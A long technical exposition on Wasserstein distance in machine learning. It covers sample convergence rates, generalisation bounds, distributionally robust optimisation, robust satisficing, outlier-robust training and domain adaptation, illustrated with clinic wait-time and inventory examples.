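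Smoothing the records into a continuous estimate doesn't help in the worst case either. Suppose a grid of 2n points in the cube, with neighbours a distance s of order n^(−1/d) apart, is grouped into n pairs of neighbours. A coin toss for each pair decides which point gets probability 1/n and which gets none, and P is the resulting distribution. A sample of n observations misses about 37% of the pairs, so it contains no information about their coin tosses. Let P′ be the distribution with those tosses reversed. Given the data, P and P′ are equally likely, and turning one into the other moves about 0.37 of the probability by at least s. By the triangle inequality, the average distance from any estimate to P and P′ is at least about 0.18·s. Extra assumptions, such as a smooth density, can allow faster rates.

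Above two dimensions, the empirical distribution does achieve n^(−1/d). Weed and Bach prove this with a coupling that works scale by scale. In a simplified version, we cut the cube into 2^(kd) cells of side 2^(−k), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. By chance, some cells contain too many records and others too few. The expected total mismatch is at most √(2^(kd)/n), and correcting it takes moves of roughly the size of a cell. The cost at scale k is therefore about

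2^(−k)·√(2^(kd)/n) = 2^(k(d/2 − 1))/√n.

In one dimension, the largest cells contribute the most to the total, which is of order n^(−1/2). In two dimensions, every scale contributes equally, which adds a logarithmic factor. When the dimension d is greater than two, the smallest cells contribute the most. If we stop subdividing when there are about as many cells as records, the cells have side length n^(−1/d), and the total is of the same order.

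### Data that vary in only a few ways

A dataset can have fifty columns but vary in only a few ways. Weed and Bach show that the rate at which the empirical distribution converges in Wasserstein-1 distance depends on this intrinsic dimension. For example, if the data lie on a smooth three-dimensional surface, the rate is about n^(−1/3), however many columns there are.

Convergence is initially even faster for clustered data. If all the data lie in m balls of radius Δ, and no two points are more than 1 apart, the expected W1 distance is at most 12·√(m/n) for every n up to m/(2Δ)². With ten clusters of radius 0.001, this bound holds for samples of up to 2.5 million records, and a million records give an expected distance of at most 0.038. In larger samples, variation within the clusters matters more, and the rate can slow to n^(−1/d). Extrapolating from the rate in small samples is therefore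 risky.

W1(P_n, P) is unlikely to be far above its expected value, because changing one record changes the distance by at most the diameter of the space divided by n. For data with D columns, each between 0 and 1, *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) shows that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the distance is at most of order n^(−1/d) + √(D·log(1/ξ)/n), for any d above the intrinsic dimension. The second term accounts for unlucky samples. It is the only term that includes D, and it shrinks faster than the first as n grows. *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (2026) uses the observed sample to narrow down the possible distributions, and gets much tighter bounds than those that depend only on n.

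### One utility instead of all of them

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, some function with Lipschitz constant 1 has averages under P_n and P that differ by exactly the W1 distance between them. For one such function on the cube, the distance from x to the nearest record, the difference is close enough to W1 to explain the slow rate. This function is zero at every record, so its average under P_n is zero, but its average under P is at least 0.117 with 1,000 records in ten dimensions.

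A patient's utility u doesn't depend on which records the clinic collected. If u is fixed before anyone draws the sample, the typical error of its sample average is its standard deviation divided by √n. In the cube, a utility with L = 1 varies by at most 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. With 1,000 records, the typical error is at most 0.016 in any dimension.

The same rate holds for a limited class of decision rules. Suppose there are K rules, each with a utility that varies by at most B. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample averages for all K rules are within

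B·√(ln(2K/δ)/(2n))

of their true values. For B = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.043 for one rule and 0.073 for 1,000 rules. For rules with p adjustable parameters, a similar argument usually gives an error of order √(p/n), up to a logarithm. The number of parameters is then under a square root instead of in the exponent. This advantage disappears if the class is rich enough to memorise individual records, because it can then contain functions much like the distance to the nearest record.

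So a guarantee under distribution shift needs W1 only for the shift itself. If e_n is the error for the utility or class at hand, and W1(P, Q) is at most r, then

E_Q[u] ≥ (average of u in the sample) − e_n − L·r.

This still requires a value for r, and estimating r from samples of the inputs at both sites reintroduces the dependence on dimension. Two samples of 1,000 from the same uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube are, on average, at least 0.117 apart, so an analyst could easily mistake sampling error for a shift.

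### Outcomes measured by one number

For outcomes on the line, the rate n^(−1/2) holds for all Lipschitz utilities at once. W1 is the area between the cumulative curves, and at each t the typical error of the sample's curve is √(F(t)(1 − F(t))/n), where F is the true curve. Adding these errors up gives

expected W1(P_n, P) ≤ (1/√n)·∫ √(F(t)(1 − F(t))) dt.

The integral is finite if the average of |X|^q is finite for some q above 2, a slightly stronger condition than finite variance. It is 10·0.5 = 5 minutes for the clinic's first site and 8·0.5 + 40·0.3 = 16 minutes for the second. With 1,000 waits from each site, the distances between the two samples and their true distributions add up to at most 5/√1000 + 16/√1000 ≈ 0.7 minutes on average. The estimated distance between the sites is therefore off by at most 0.7 minutes on average, compared with a true distance of 5 minutes.

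Measuring the shift in waits can therefore take far less data than measuring the shift in patients' records. But the clinic can compare records before it uses the rule at the new site, while it usually has to try the rule there, at least on a small scale, to observe the waits.

### Robust training with a smaller ball

Early guarantees for distributionally robust training relied on a Wasserstein ball around P_n large enough to contain P with high probability. Gao explains in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this requires a radius of order n^(−1/max(2, d)). But the guarantee only requires the worst-case loss over the ball to be at least the true expected loss for the rules under consideration, and a much smaller ball can satisfy this without containing P.

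Gao starts with a single loss. Suppose that for some τ,

W1(Q, P) ≤ √(τ·KL(Q‖P)) for every Q.

This holds if the tails of P are about as light as those of a normal distribution. If no two outcomes are more than D apart, Pinsker's inequality gives it with τ = D²/2. For a loss with Lipschitz constant L, the true expected loss is then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), at most

(average loss in the sample) + L·√(τ·t/n).

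If the loss keeps its steepest slope far from the data, and distributions in the ball may put probability there, the worst-case expected loss over a ball of radius ε is exactly L·ε above the sample average. A radius of √(τ·t/n) is then enough. For a million records from the ten-dimensional cube and 95% confidence, that radius is 0.0012, while a ball that contains P needs a radius of at least 0.059.

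For a whole class of losses, the radius also depends on how rich the class is, and the guarantee has an error of order 1/n, up to logarithms. For linear predictions with a Lipschitz loss and light-tailed inputs, Gao finds a radius of order 1/√n that doesn't grow with the number of inputs when the distance is Euclidean. For a newsvendor who sets the order as a linear function of d features, the radius is of order √(d/n), up to a logarithm. Gao also multiplies this radius by the ratio of the larger of the newsvendor's two prices to the smaller, because the cost may be less steep in the direction where the ball allows large moves.

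*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) removes the conditions on slope and smoothness, so its theorem covers neural networks with kinks in their activation functions. The data must lie in a compact space, and the class of continuous losses must have finite Dudley entropy. This entropy measures the richness of the class by taking the square root of the logarithm of the number of losses that can be told apart at a given scale, then adding up the results over all scales. It is finite for many models with finitely many bounded parameters, but infinite for the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant 1 when the data have two or more dimensions.

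Under these conditions, a radius above α/√n is enough, for large n, to make the worst-case loss exceed the true expected loss with no error term. The radius must also not be too large. Le and Malick define a critical radius. For each loss function, they average the distance from each data point to the nearest point where that loss is highest, and the critical radius is the smallest of these averages. Above it, the worst-case loss for some rule equals that rule's highest possible loss, so the guarantee for that rule is useless.

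The theorem's main weakness is the constant α, which depends on a quantity that Le and Malick can estimate only for linear and logistic regression. For linear regression with parameters that can be zero, their estimate makes α at least 384, so a radius of 0.1 requires over 14 million records. The theorem explains why the dimension need not appear in the rate, but it does not give a practical way to choose a radius. Gao notes that practitioners often choose it by cross-validation, testing candidate values on data held back from training.

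A ball whose radius shrinks like 1/√n covers sampling error, but a shift between two clinics does not shrink as one of them collects more records. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, keep the radius fixed. They bound the error in using the sample to estimate the lowest worst-case loss that any rule can achieve over the ball around P. For losses between 0 and β that are Lipschitz in the inputs, the probability that the estimate is too high by at least 2D_n + ε is at most exp(−2nε²/β²), and the same bound holds for estimates that are too low. D_n measures the richness of the class and goes to zero under further conditions.

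Birrell and Shen also cover neighbourhoods that allow the records' weights to change as well as their positions. A divergence penalises reweighting the records, and a transport cost penalises moving them. These results apply only to classification and require enough examples of every class.

### Distances between learned rules

A fixed utility is easy to estimate because it does not depend on the sample, but a learned rule does, and it usually does better on the training examples than on new ones. The generalisation error is the expected loss on a new example minus the average loss on the training examples. Some bounds limit this error for every rule in a class at once. Another approach measures how much each training example influences the learned rule, using the W1 distance between distributions of rules.

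Let H be the rule that a training algorithm produces from examples Z_1, …, Z_n, drawn independently from P. H is random because the sample is. Choose a ground metric on rules, such as the Euclidean distance between their parameters, and suppose that for every example z the loss ℓ(h, z) has Lipschitz constant L as a function of the rule h. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance*, prove that the size of the expected generalisation error is at most

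(L/n)·Σ E[W1(distribution of H given Z_i, distribution of H)],

where the sum runs over the n examples.

To prove this, let H′ be a rule trained on a separate sample. Since H′ is independent of Z_i, its expected loss on Z_i equals the expected loss of H on a new example. The expected generalisation error is therefore the average over i of

E[ℓ(H′, Z_i)] − E[ℓ(H, Z_i)].

For a fixed value Z_i = z, both terms are expectations of the same function ℓ(·, z), one under the overall distribution of H and the other under its distribution given Z_i = z. By the basic bound, they differ by at most L times the W1 distance between these distributions. Averaging over z and i gives the result.

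Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate the bound with an algorithm that estimates the mean of a normal distribution by the sample average. The loss is the distance between the estimate and an observation. In one dimension with standard deviation σ, learning one observation z shifts the centre of the estimate's distribution by (z − mean)/n and barely changes its spread. The bound is therefore about 0.8·σ/n, and so is the true error. The table compares other bounds for n = 100. Mutual information, used in the last two rows, measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

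| Quantity | Value for n = 100 |
|---|---|
| True generalisation error | 0.008σ |
| W1 between rules, given one example | 0.008σ |
| W1 between rules, given the whole sample | 0.113σ |
| W1 between examples, given the rule | 0.080σ |
| Mutual information with one example | about 0.1σ |
| Mutual information with the whole sample | infinite |

The older bound in the third row compares the distribution of H given the whole sample with its overall distribution. Given the whole sample, the estimate is a single number, and its distance from an estimate on a fresh sample is of order σ/√n. The bound in the fourth row reverses the conditioning and compares an example's distribution given H with P, so the loss must be Lipschitz in the data instead of in the rule.

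### The comparison with mutual information

The mutual information I(H; S) between the rule and the sample S is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent. For a loss with range B, Xu and Raginsky bounded the expected generalisation error by B·√(I(H; S)/(2n)). *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) notes that this bound can be infinite for deterministic algorithms with continuous parameters. W1 can remain finite for deterministic training, because the W1 distance from a single point to a spread-out distribution is finite whenever the average distance from that point is finite.

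One remedy is to bound the error for each example separately, using the information I(H; Z_i) that H contains about that example, and then average the bounds. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) describes this technique. The other examples act as noise, so the information is usually finite. When estimating a normal mean, I(H; Z_i) is about 1/(2n), but the bound depends on its square root, so it shrinks only like 1/√n.

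For bounded losses, the W1 bound implies these information bounds. With any two different rules at distance 1, W1 is again the total variation distance and L = B. Pinsker's inequality then gives

(B/n)·Σ √(I(H; Z_i)/2) ≤ B·√(I(H; S)/(2n)).

The total variation bound can't exceed B, so it stays finite even when the information is infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* also constructs a case in which the bound with I(H; S) is at most 1.7 times the true error. In that case, no bound that holds for every algorithm can be smaller by more than that factor. If the loss has light tails but is neither bounded nor Lipschitz in the rule, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues recommend the information bounds.

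Conditional mutual information also avoids infinite values. The setup has n pairs of examples, and a coin toss decides which example in each pair goes into the training set. The bound depends on how much information the rule provides about the coin tosses when all 2n examples are known. This information is at most n·ln 2. The approach also has a W1 version, and *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the W1 version implies the conditional-information bound for bounded losses.

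### Refinements and remaining limits

Some algorithms treat examples unequally, for instance by giving less weight to noisy records. *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Convexity of Information Measures* (Aminian, Bu and colleagues, 2022) averages the n conditional distributions of H for each value z before computing W1. If z shifts the rule up at one position in the sample and down at another, the shifts partly cancel. The resulting bound is never larger than the one-example bound, and equals it when the algorithm treats all examples alike.

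Later work adapts the idea to particular losses and algorithms. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) replaces the Lipschitz condition on the loss with one on its gradient, and W1 with W2. This allows squared error with unbounded parameters. *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* (2025) studies algorithms that return a normal distribution over parameters instead of a single rule. If the coordinates are independent, the W2 distance between two such distributions depends only on how much their means and standard deviations differ:

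W2² = ‖m − m′‖² + ‖s − s′‖².

Since W1 is never larger than W2, this formula also bounds W1 without any search for a coupling.

For most algorithms, the distribution of H is harder to calculate because it depends on the unknown P, and estimating it from repeated training runs would take a lot of computation for a large model. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is difficult to evaluate, and leave high-probability versions of their bound to future work. Their bound limits the average error over all possible training samples, so the error for the one sample a clinic has could exceed the bound.

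If the loss also has Lipschitz constant L_x in the data, we can add the cost of a shift from P to Q. With L_h for the constant in the rule, the expected loss under Q is at most

(expected training loss) + (L_h/n)·Σ E[W1(distribution of H given Z_i, distribution of H)] + L_x·W1(P, Q).

The second term, which compares rules, shrinks with more data if each example's influence also shrinks. More examples from P do not change the third term, which compares data distributions.

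## Training a rule to withstand shift

Training can select a rule whose loss rises much more slowly than that of other rules when the data change, although it cannot bring P and Q closer together. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares three training methods by the regret of the learned rule under Q. Empirical risk minimisation makes no allowance for a shift. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball. Robust satisficing allows a higher loss on the training data in exchange for a loss that rises more slowly under a shift.

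### Training on the average loss

Let ℓ(h, z) be the loss of rule h on example z, and suppose that for every rule it has Lipschitz constant at most L in z. Write V_P and V_Q for the lowest expected losses that any rule achieves under P and under Q. For empirical risk minimisation on n records from P, Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

regret under Q ≤ L·W1(P, Q) + (V_P − V_Q) + sampling error.

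The rule's expected loss under P is at most V_P plus the sampling error, and replacing P with Q adds at most L·W1. Subtracting V_Q from the loss under Q gives the regret. The difference V_P − V_Q is also at most L·W1, which gives the earlier bound of 2L·W1. This difference is negative when the target problem is harder than the source problem, meaning that the best rule for Q has a higher expected loss than the best rule for P.

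An example shows that the term L·W1 cannot be improved. The decision is a number a between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − a·z|, and z is always 1 under the source distribution P. Empirical risk minimisation chooses a = 1, which has no loss under P. Its expected loss under the target distribution Q is the average of |z − 1|, which equals W1(P, Q) because P puts all its probability at 1. If z is always 3 under Q, the loss is 2. The choice a = 1/3 would have had no loss, so the regret is also 2.

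### The worst distribution in a ball

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the rule whose worst expected loss is lowest, here over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P_n. Written for losses, the earlier formula for the worst case, known as the dual, is

worst expected loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ·ε + (1/n)·Σ max over z of [ℓ(h, z) − λ·d(z, z_i)] }.

To derive it, suppose the imaginary opponent may move the records z_i by at most ε on average. We subtract λ times the average distance moved from the expected loss and add λ·ε. This never lowers the result for an opponent who keeps to the limit. Without the limit, the opponent can treat each record separately and move it to the z that maximises ℓ(h, z) − λ·d(z, z_i). The right-hand side is therefore at least the worst expected loss within the limit, for every λ.

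To see that some λ gives equality, let v(ε) be the worst expected loss as a function of the radius. v is concave, because an opponent who mixes two plans half and half uses the average of their distances and gets the average of their losses. For ε > 0, some straight line therefore touches the curve at ε and lies on or above it everywhere. Let λ be the slope of that line, which is the rate at which the worst expected loss rises with the radius. With a penalty of λ per unit of average distance, the opponent gains nothing by moving the records further than ε on average, so replacing the limit with this penalty gives equality.

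The maximum over z can still be hard to compute. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) gives a finite convex programme for losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. For other losses, *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) replaces each maximum with a smooth approximation estimated from random points near the record. Its convergence analysis assumes costs comparable to squared distance, so it does not cover W1.

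### From the ball to a penalty

Let L_h be the Lipschitz constant of the loss of one particular rule h. As before, setting λ = L_h gives

worst expected loss ≤ (average loss in the sample) + ε·L_h.

For a convex loss on an unbounded space, this is an equality, because with any λ below L_h the opponent could gain without limit by moving a record further and further away. Distributionally robust training then minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the rule's Lipschitz constant, a method known as Lipschitz regularisation.

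Linear regression with absolute loss shows what the penalty looks like. A rule with weights w predicts y by w·x, and its loss is |y − w·x|. Suppose the opponent can change the inputs x but not the outcome y. A change of Δ in the inputs changes the prediction by w·Δ, which is at most ‖w‖\*·‖Δ‖. Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, the largest change in prediction that an input change of length 1 can cause. So L_h = ‖w‖\*, and training minimises

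(1/n)·Σ |y_i − w·x_i| + ε·‖w‖\*.

Suppose the clinic predicts waits with weights of 3 minutes per point of severity and 4 minutes per patient already waiting. If the distance between inputs is Euclidean, the dual norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a radius of 0.1 adds 0.5 minutes to the average error. If the distance is the larger of the two changes, the opponent can change both inputs by 0.1. The dual norm is then 3 + 4 = 7, and the radius adds 0.7 minutes. This sum of absolute weights is the penalty in the lasso, a method that sets many weights to zero. If the opponent can also change y, and that change counts towards the distance, L_h is the larger of ‖w‖\* and 1. Reducing ‖w‖\* below 1 then gives no further protection.

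The penalty affects training only if L_h differs between rules. If a newsvendor loses more on a missed sale than on an unsold paper, L_h equals the cost of a missed sale for every order quantity, so the penalty is constant. Li and colleagues note that W1 training without further restrictions then gives the same order quantity as empirical risk minimisation.

For bounded data or non-convex losses, the penalty can overstate the worst case. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*, replace L_h in the penalty with the largest rise in loss per unit of distance from any record to any other point. They prove that, with high probability and under conditions on the losses, the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss by at least a fixed fraction of this new penalty and at most the whole of it. Robust training therefore favours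 rules with less steep losses even where the exact equivalence fails.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a common defence against inputs altered to mislead a model. It changes each training input in the most harmful way within a distance ε and trains on the result. This corresponds to training against the worst distribution in a W-infinity ball of radius ε, where W-infinity limits the furthest move instead of the average one. A W1 ball of the same radius contains this ball, so its worst case is at least as bad.

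For linear regression with absolute loss, the worst case is the same whether every input can move by up to ε or the inputs can move by ε on average. Moving every input by ε in the direction that increases its error adds ε·‖w‖\* to each error, which is the whole W1 penalty. For squared error the two worst cases differ, because the W1 opponent can move a share 1/m of the probability a distance m·ε. The average distance is still ε, but the added squared error is about m·ε²·‖w‖\*², which grows without limit as m does. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) therefore studies squared error with distances from W2 up to W-infinity. For all of these distances, the opponent gives each record its own limit t_i and adds t_i·‖w‖\* to its absolute error before squaring. Adversarial training is the case in which every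 record has the same limit.

### Fixing an acceptable loss

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, asks for an acceptable expected loss τ instead of a radius. It then looks for the rule with the smallest k such that

E_Q[ℓ(h, z)] ≤ τ + k·W1(Q, P_n) for every distribution Q.

The rule's fragility, k, limits how fast the expected loss can rise above τ as the distribution moves away from the data. The slack, s, is the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest average loss any rule achieves on the sample. A larger slack allows a smaller k. Even with no slack, k is at most L, because the rule with the lowest average loss satisfies the condition with k = L.

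For regression with absolute loss and movable inputs, k is again ‖w‖\*. Robust satisficing chooses the smallest weights whose average error is at most τ, while distributionally robust training adds the size of the weights to the error. Both trade error against the size of the weights. Li and colleagues cite a more general 2025 proof by Wang and others that the two methods have the same family of solutions for a broad class of convex problems. With the right radius and the right τ, they could therefore give the same rule. The practical question is which of these numbers people can choose sensibly.

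In the example with loss |1 − a·z|, a slack of 0.6 leads to a = 0.4 and k = 0.4. Compared with a = 1, this lowers the loss from 2 to 0.2 if z is always 3 in the target, but raises it from 0 to 0.6 if nothing shifts. Distributionally robust training changes a more abruptly. The worst expected loss is 1 − a + ε·a, so the best choice is a = 1 for any radius ε below 1 and a = 0 for any radius above 1.

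### The three bounds side by side

Li and colleagues prove a bound on the regret under Q for each method. All three include V_P − V_Q and a sampling error. The other terms are:

| Training method | Effect of the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | L·W1(P, Q) | 0 |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | L·max(W1(P, Q) − ε, 0) | Λ(ε) |
| Robust satisficing | k·W1(P, Q) | s |

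In the second row, only the part of the shift outside the ball counts. For the rule that is best under P, Λ(ε) is the worst expected loss over a ball of radius ε around P, minus the expected loss under P. For robust satisficing, the whole shift counts, but it is multiplied by k instead of L, and the slack replaces Λ(ε).

Of the two robust methods in the table, distributionally robust optimisation improves on empirical risk minimisation by less than it appears to, because the constant L has to cover every rule, including ones that nobody would choose. With unlimited data, empirical risk minimisation finds the best rule under P, and by the definition of Λ its loss rises by at most Λ(W1(P, Q)) under the shift. Since Λ grows by at most L per unit of radius, this bound is no larger than the total in the second row, whatever ε is.

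A better argument for distributionally robust training is that no other rule has a lower worst expected loss over the ball. The bound doesn't reflect this advantage because its proof compares the robust rule with the best rule under P. In the example with a radius of 3, the robust choice a = 0 always has a loss of 1, while a = 1 can have an expected loss of 3, yet the penalty in the bound is Λ(3) = 3. The bound for robust satisficing does show a gain in this example, since with a slack of 0.6 it is 0.4·W1 + 0.6, which is below W1 once the shift exceeds 1.

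The sampling errors are of order 1/√n rather than n^(−1/d). By the dual formula, the worst expected loss depends on the data through an average over records, so the proofs only need to control the error of such averages, not the distance between P_n and P. The constants are large, however. If no two examples are more than D apart, the sampling error includes a term of 72·L·D/√n for distributionally robust optimisation and 48·L·D/√n for robust satisficing. L·W1 can never exceed L·D, but these terms stay above L·D until n passes 5,184 and 2,304 respectively. Reducing them to a hundredth of L·D takes about 52 million and 23 million records.

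### Knowing the size or the direction of a shift

To compare the robust methods fairly, Li and colleagues assume that both are given the size of the shift, W1(P, Q), but not its direction. Distributionally robust training can use this size as its radius, so its shift term disappears. For robust satisficing, they set τ to the worst expected loss of the empirical risk minimisation rule over the same ball. The two methods then have equal robustness penalties, up to sampling error, but robust satisficing still has the term k·W1(P, Q), so the bound favours distributionally robust training.

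Suppose we know the direction of the shift but have to guess its size, as when demand is about to rise in known proportions. The guess picks out one future distribution. Its distance from P becomes the radius, and the ordinary rule's loss under it becomes τ. Robust satisficing now incurs a smaller penalty, up to sampling error, because it prepares for the guessed distribution instead of the worst one at that distance. Its shift term is also lower if the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L times the true one. With k = 0.6·L, that is at most 40% of the true distance.

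If the guessed shift is at least as large as the true shift, distributionally robust training has no shift term but still has the larger penalty, so the bounds do not show which method is better. If the known direction is the worst one, the penalties are equal and distributionally robust training has the advantage, unless the guess is far too small.

Li and colleagues test this on a seller who stocks two products. Demand for each is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 2. An unsold unit costs 1, and a missing unit costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. The seller can order at most 105 units in total. The opponent may only move the mean of the normal distribution, because an unrestricted W1 ball would not change the seller's order.

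When the size of the shift was known and each size was tested in 500 random directions, distributionally robust orders had lower losses overall than robust satisficing orders, which did worse than the ordinary order. Robust sellers order more of the second product, whose shortages cost more. The extra stock saves a lot if demand for that product rises, and loses a smaller amount if demand for the first product rises instead.

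When the direction of the shift was known, its true size was 16 units, or eight standard deviations, and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times that. When demand rose mainly for the second product, both robust methods could beat the ordinary order if the guess was much too small, and robust satisficing could do best. Distributionally robust orders were better when the guess was too large. When demand rose mainly for the first product, robust satisficing got worse quickly as the guess grew. Distributionally robust orders stayed close to the ordinary one for small guesses but also got worse for large ones. Robustness helped when it protected the product whose demand rose most. Because there was room for only 105 units and total demand averaged 100 before the shift, protecting one product soon meant ordering less of the other.

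A second study has ten stores, each with a mean demand of 20 units and room for 40. The stores order stock in advance at 5, 10 or 20 per unit. Once they see demand, they can move stock between stores, at 2 per unit of distance, or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand then shifts upwards by a distance of 4 in a known direction, which adds at most about 13 units to a total of 200. Li and colleagues evaluate each order on 1,000 simulated demands.

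When the guess was below 4, both robust methods were generally cheaper than empirical risk minimisation, and robust satisficing was cheapest if the guess was far too low. When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of early stock:

| Price of early stock | Result when the guess is too high |
|---|---|
| 5 | Distributionally robust orders cost much more than both alternatives |
| 10 | Mixed |
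| 20 | Distributionally robust orders can cost less than robust satisficing |

Early stock at a price of 5 is much cheaper than emergency orders at 30. As the guessed shift grew, the distributionally robust stores soon bought so much early stock that they hardly needed emergency orders, and buying even more only left them with unsold stock. At a price of 20 they bought more sparingly, while robust satisficing kept increasing its orders in rough proportion to the guessed shift. Robust satisficing did better on the most expensive 5% of cases in most settings. Repeating the experiment with a true shift of 3 gave broadly similar results.

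### How to choose the radius

Both robust methods need a number that the training data don't provide. Cross-validation on source data can be used to choose a radius for sampling error, but it can't measure how far a future population will differ. Li and colleagues accept that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, so they assume partial information.

There is a better way to choose the radius when sampling error is the only concern. Stefansson and colleagues show that in linear regression with squared error, the radius can be chosen without knowing how noisy the outcomes are. Their condition compares the radius with a ratio that has the noise in both its numerator and denominator, so the scale of the noise cancels. With normal noise and bounded inputs, a radius of order 1/√n then gives an average squared prediction error of the same order on the training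 inputs.

For a real shift, robust satisficing removes the need to choose a radius. A clinic may not know how far apart two populations are, but it may know that it can tolerate an average error of 12 minutes when the best possible is 10. The resulting guarantee covers every distance, and k bounds how far the average error can rise above 12 minutes per unit of shift. The clinic still has to judge whether k is small enough, which depends on how large a shift it expects.

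### Too much caution and unrealistic worst cases

Training a rule against an opponent who always does the most harm can make the rule useless. In the regressions that Stefansson and colleagues study, a large enough radius makes all the weights zero, so the rule ignores every input. Distributionally robust optimisation was partly a response to this kind of problem. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. They contrast it with robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst single outcome and ignores probabilities.

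Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann also defend planning for the worst case by pointing to ambiguity aversion. In Ellsberg's thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture. This shows that some people want protection against unknown probabilities, but not how much protection a clinic should choose for its patients. Results on new data are more persuasive. Villuendas and colleagues tested their version on traffic routing and on choosing connections in a network. On new data, decisions from empirical risk minimisation had higher costs than predicted, while the robust decisions had lower costs than predicted.

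A related objection is that the worst distribution may be one that nobody expects, such as a tiny share of patients with enormous waits. Whether this matters depends on the loss. In regression with absolute loss, moving every input slightly is as harmful as moving a few inputs very far, so an ordinary shift can justify the penalty. For other losses, we can limit the possible outcomes or restrict the ball to a family of distributions, as in the simulation with two products. This makes the worst case more plausible, but the guarantee then covers only shifts within those limits.

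### Contaminated data

The discussion so far has assumed that the records are correct. But W1 is sensitive to distant outcomes, so a few badly wrong records can move P_n a long way in W1. The ball around P_n would then be centered far from the true distribution, and a radius large enough to include that distribution would make the ball too large to be useful.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, allow for a shift of up to ρ in Wasserstein distance and arbitrary errors in a fraction α of the data. Their distance removes the fraction α of the probability whose removal reduces the Wasserstein distance most, then measures what is left. With this change alone, the opponent could put a fraction α of the probability anywhere, so they also require the distributions in the ball to have limited variance.

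If the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the regret of the resulting rule is at most a constant times

L\*·(ρ + √(d·α)),

where d is the number of dimensions and L\* is the Lipschitz constant of the best rule's loss. No method can improve on this order for every class of Lipschitz losses. With ten dimensions, √(d·α) is 1 if a tenth of the data are wrong and 0.1 if one record in a thousand is. If the best rule's loss depends on only a few linear combinations of the data, their number replaces d. With a finite sample, ρ must also cover the distance between the sample and its source, which in general brings back the n^(−1/d) rate.

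The dual formula changes in two ways. The opponent may discard a fraction α of the records as errors, and it drops those with the lowest values of the inner maximum. A second multiplier also adds a penalty on squared distance from a robust estimate of the centre of the data, such as an average that leaves out extreme values. This stops a distant error from dominating the result, because the opponent is penalized for leaving it there.

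Nietert and colleagues tested the outlier-robust method on linear regression with absolute loss and ten-dimensional data. In 90% of the data, the outcome was too high by 0.1. In the other 10%, the inputs were 8 times too large and the outcomes were −64 times their true values, so fitting these records alone would give weights −8 times the correct ones. The method had a low excess loss when it was set to allow for at least 10% outliers. Ordinary distributionally robust training had no protection against outliers, and in some simple regressions they can make its excess loss arbitrarily large.

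Nietert and colleagues show that to match the best guarantee, it is necessary and sufficient to know ρ and either α or the spread of the clean data, up to constant factors. Upper limits on all three also give a guarantee, though possibly a weaker one. But the clinic cannot use any of these settings to determine whether an unusual record is a typing error or an early example of the patients it will see next year. Training that guards against errors gives such a record less influence, which is wrong if the clinic will see more patients like that.

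## Using a learned rule in a new population

A clinic that opens a second site soon knows which patients come there, but it must wait for their outcomes. Until then, it has labelled records from the first site, which contain both the inputs and the outcome the rule should predict, and unlabelled records from the second. Learning theorists call this problem domain adaptation. The clinic can estimate the W1 distance between the distributions of inputs at the two sites, but the guarantee for its rule also contains a term it cannot estimate.

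### Predicting outcomes that nobody has recorded yet

Suppose a rule h uses a patient's inputs x to predict the probability h(x) of a wait of more than 30 minutes. Let f_P(x) and f_Q(x) be the true probabilities at the source and target sites, and P_X and Q_X the distributions of the inputs. The source error e_P(h) is the average of |h(x) − f_P(x)| under P_X, and the target error e_Q(h) is the average of |h(x) − f_Q(x)| under Q_X. If every rule in the class has Lipschitz constant at most K, then

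e_Q(h) ≤ e_P(h) + 2K·W1(P_X, Q_X) + J,

as Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, prove. J is the joint error, the smallest value of e_P(g) + e_Q(g) that any single rule g in the class can achieve.

To prove the bound, let g be the rule that achieves J. By the triangle inequality, e_Q(h) is at most e_Q(g) plus the average of |h − g| under Q_X. The function |h − g| has Lipschitz constant at most 2K, so replacing Q_X with P_X adds at most 2K·W1 to its average. Under P_X, that average is at most e_P(h) + e_P(g), again by the triangle inequality. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

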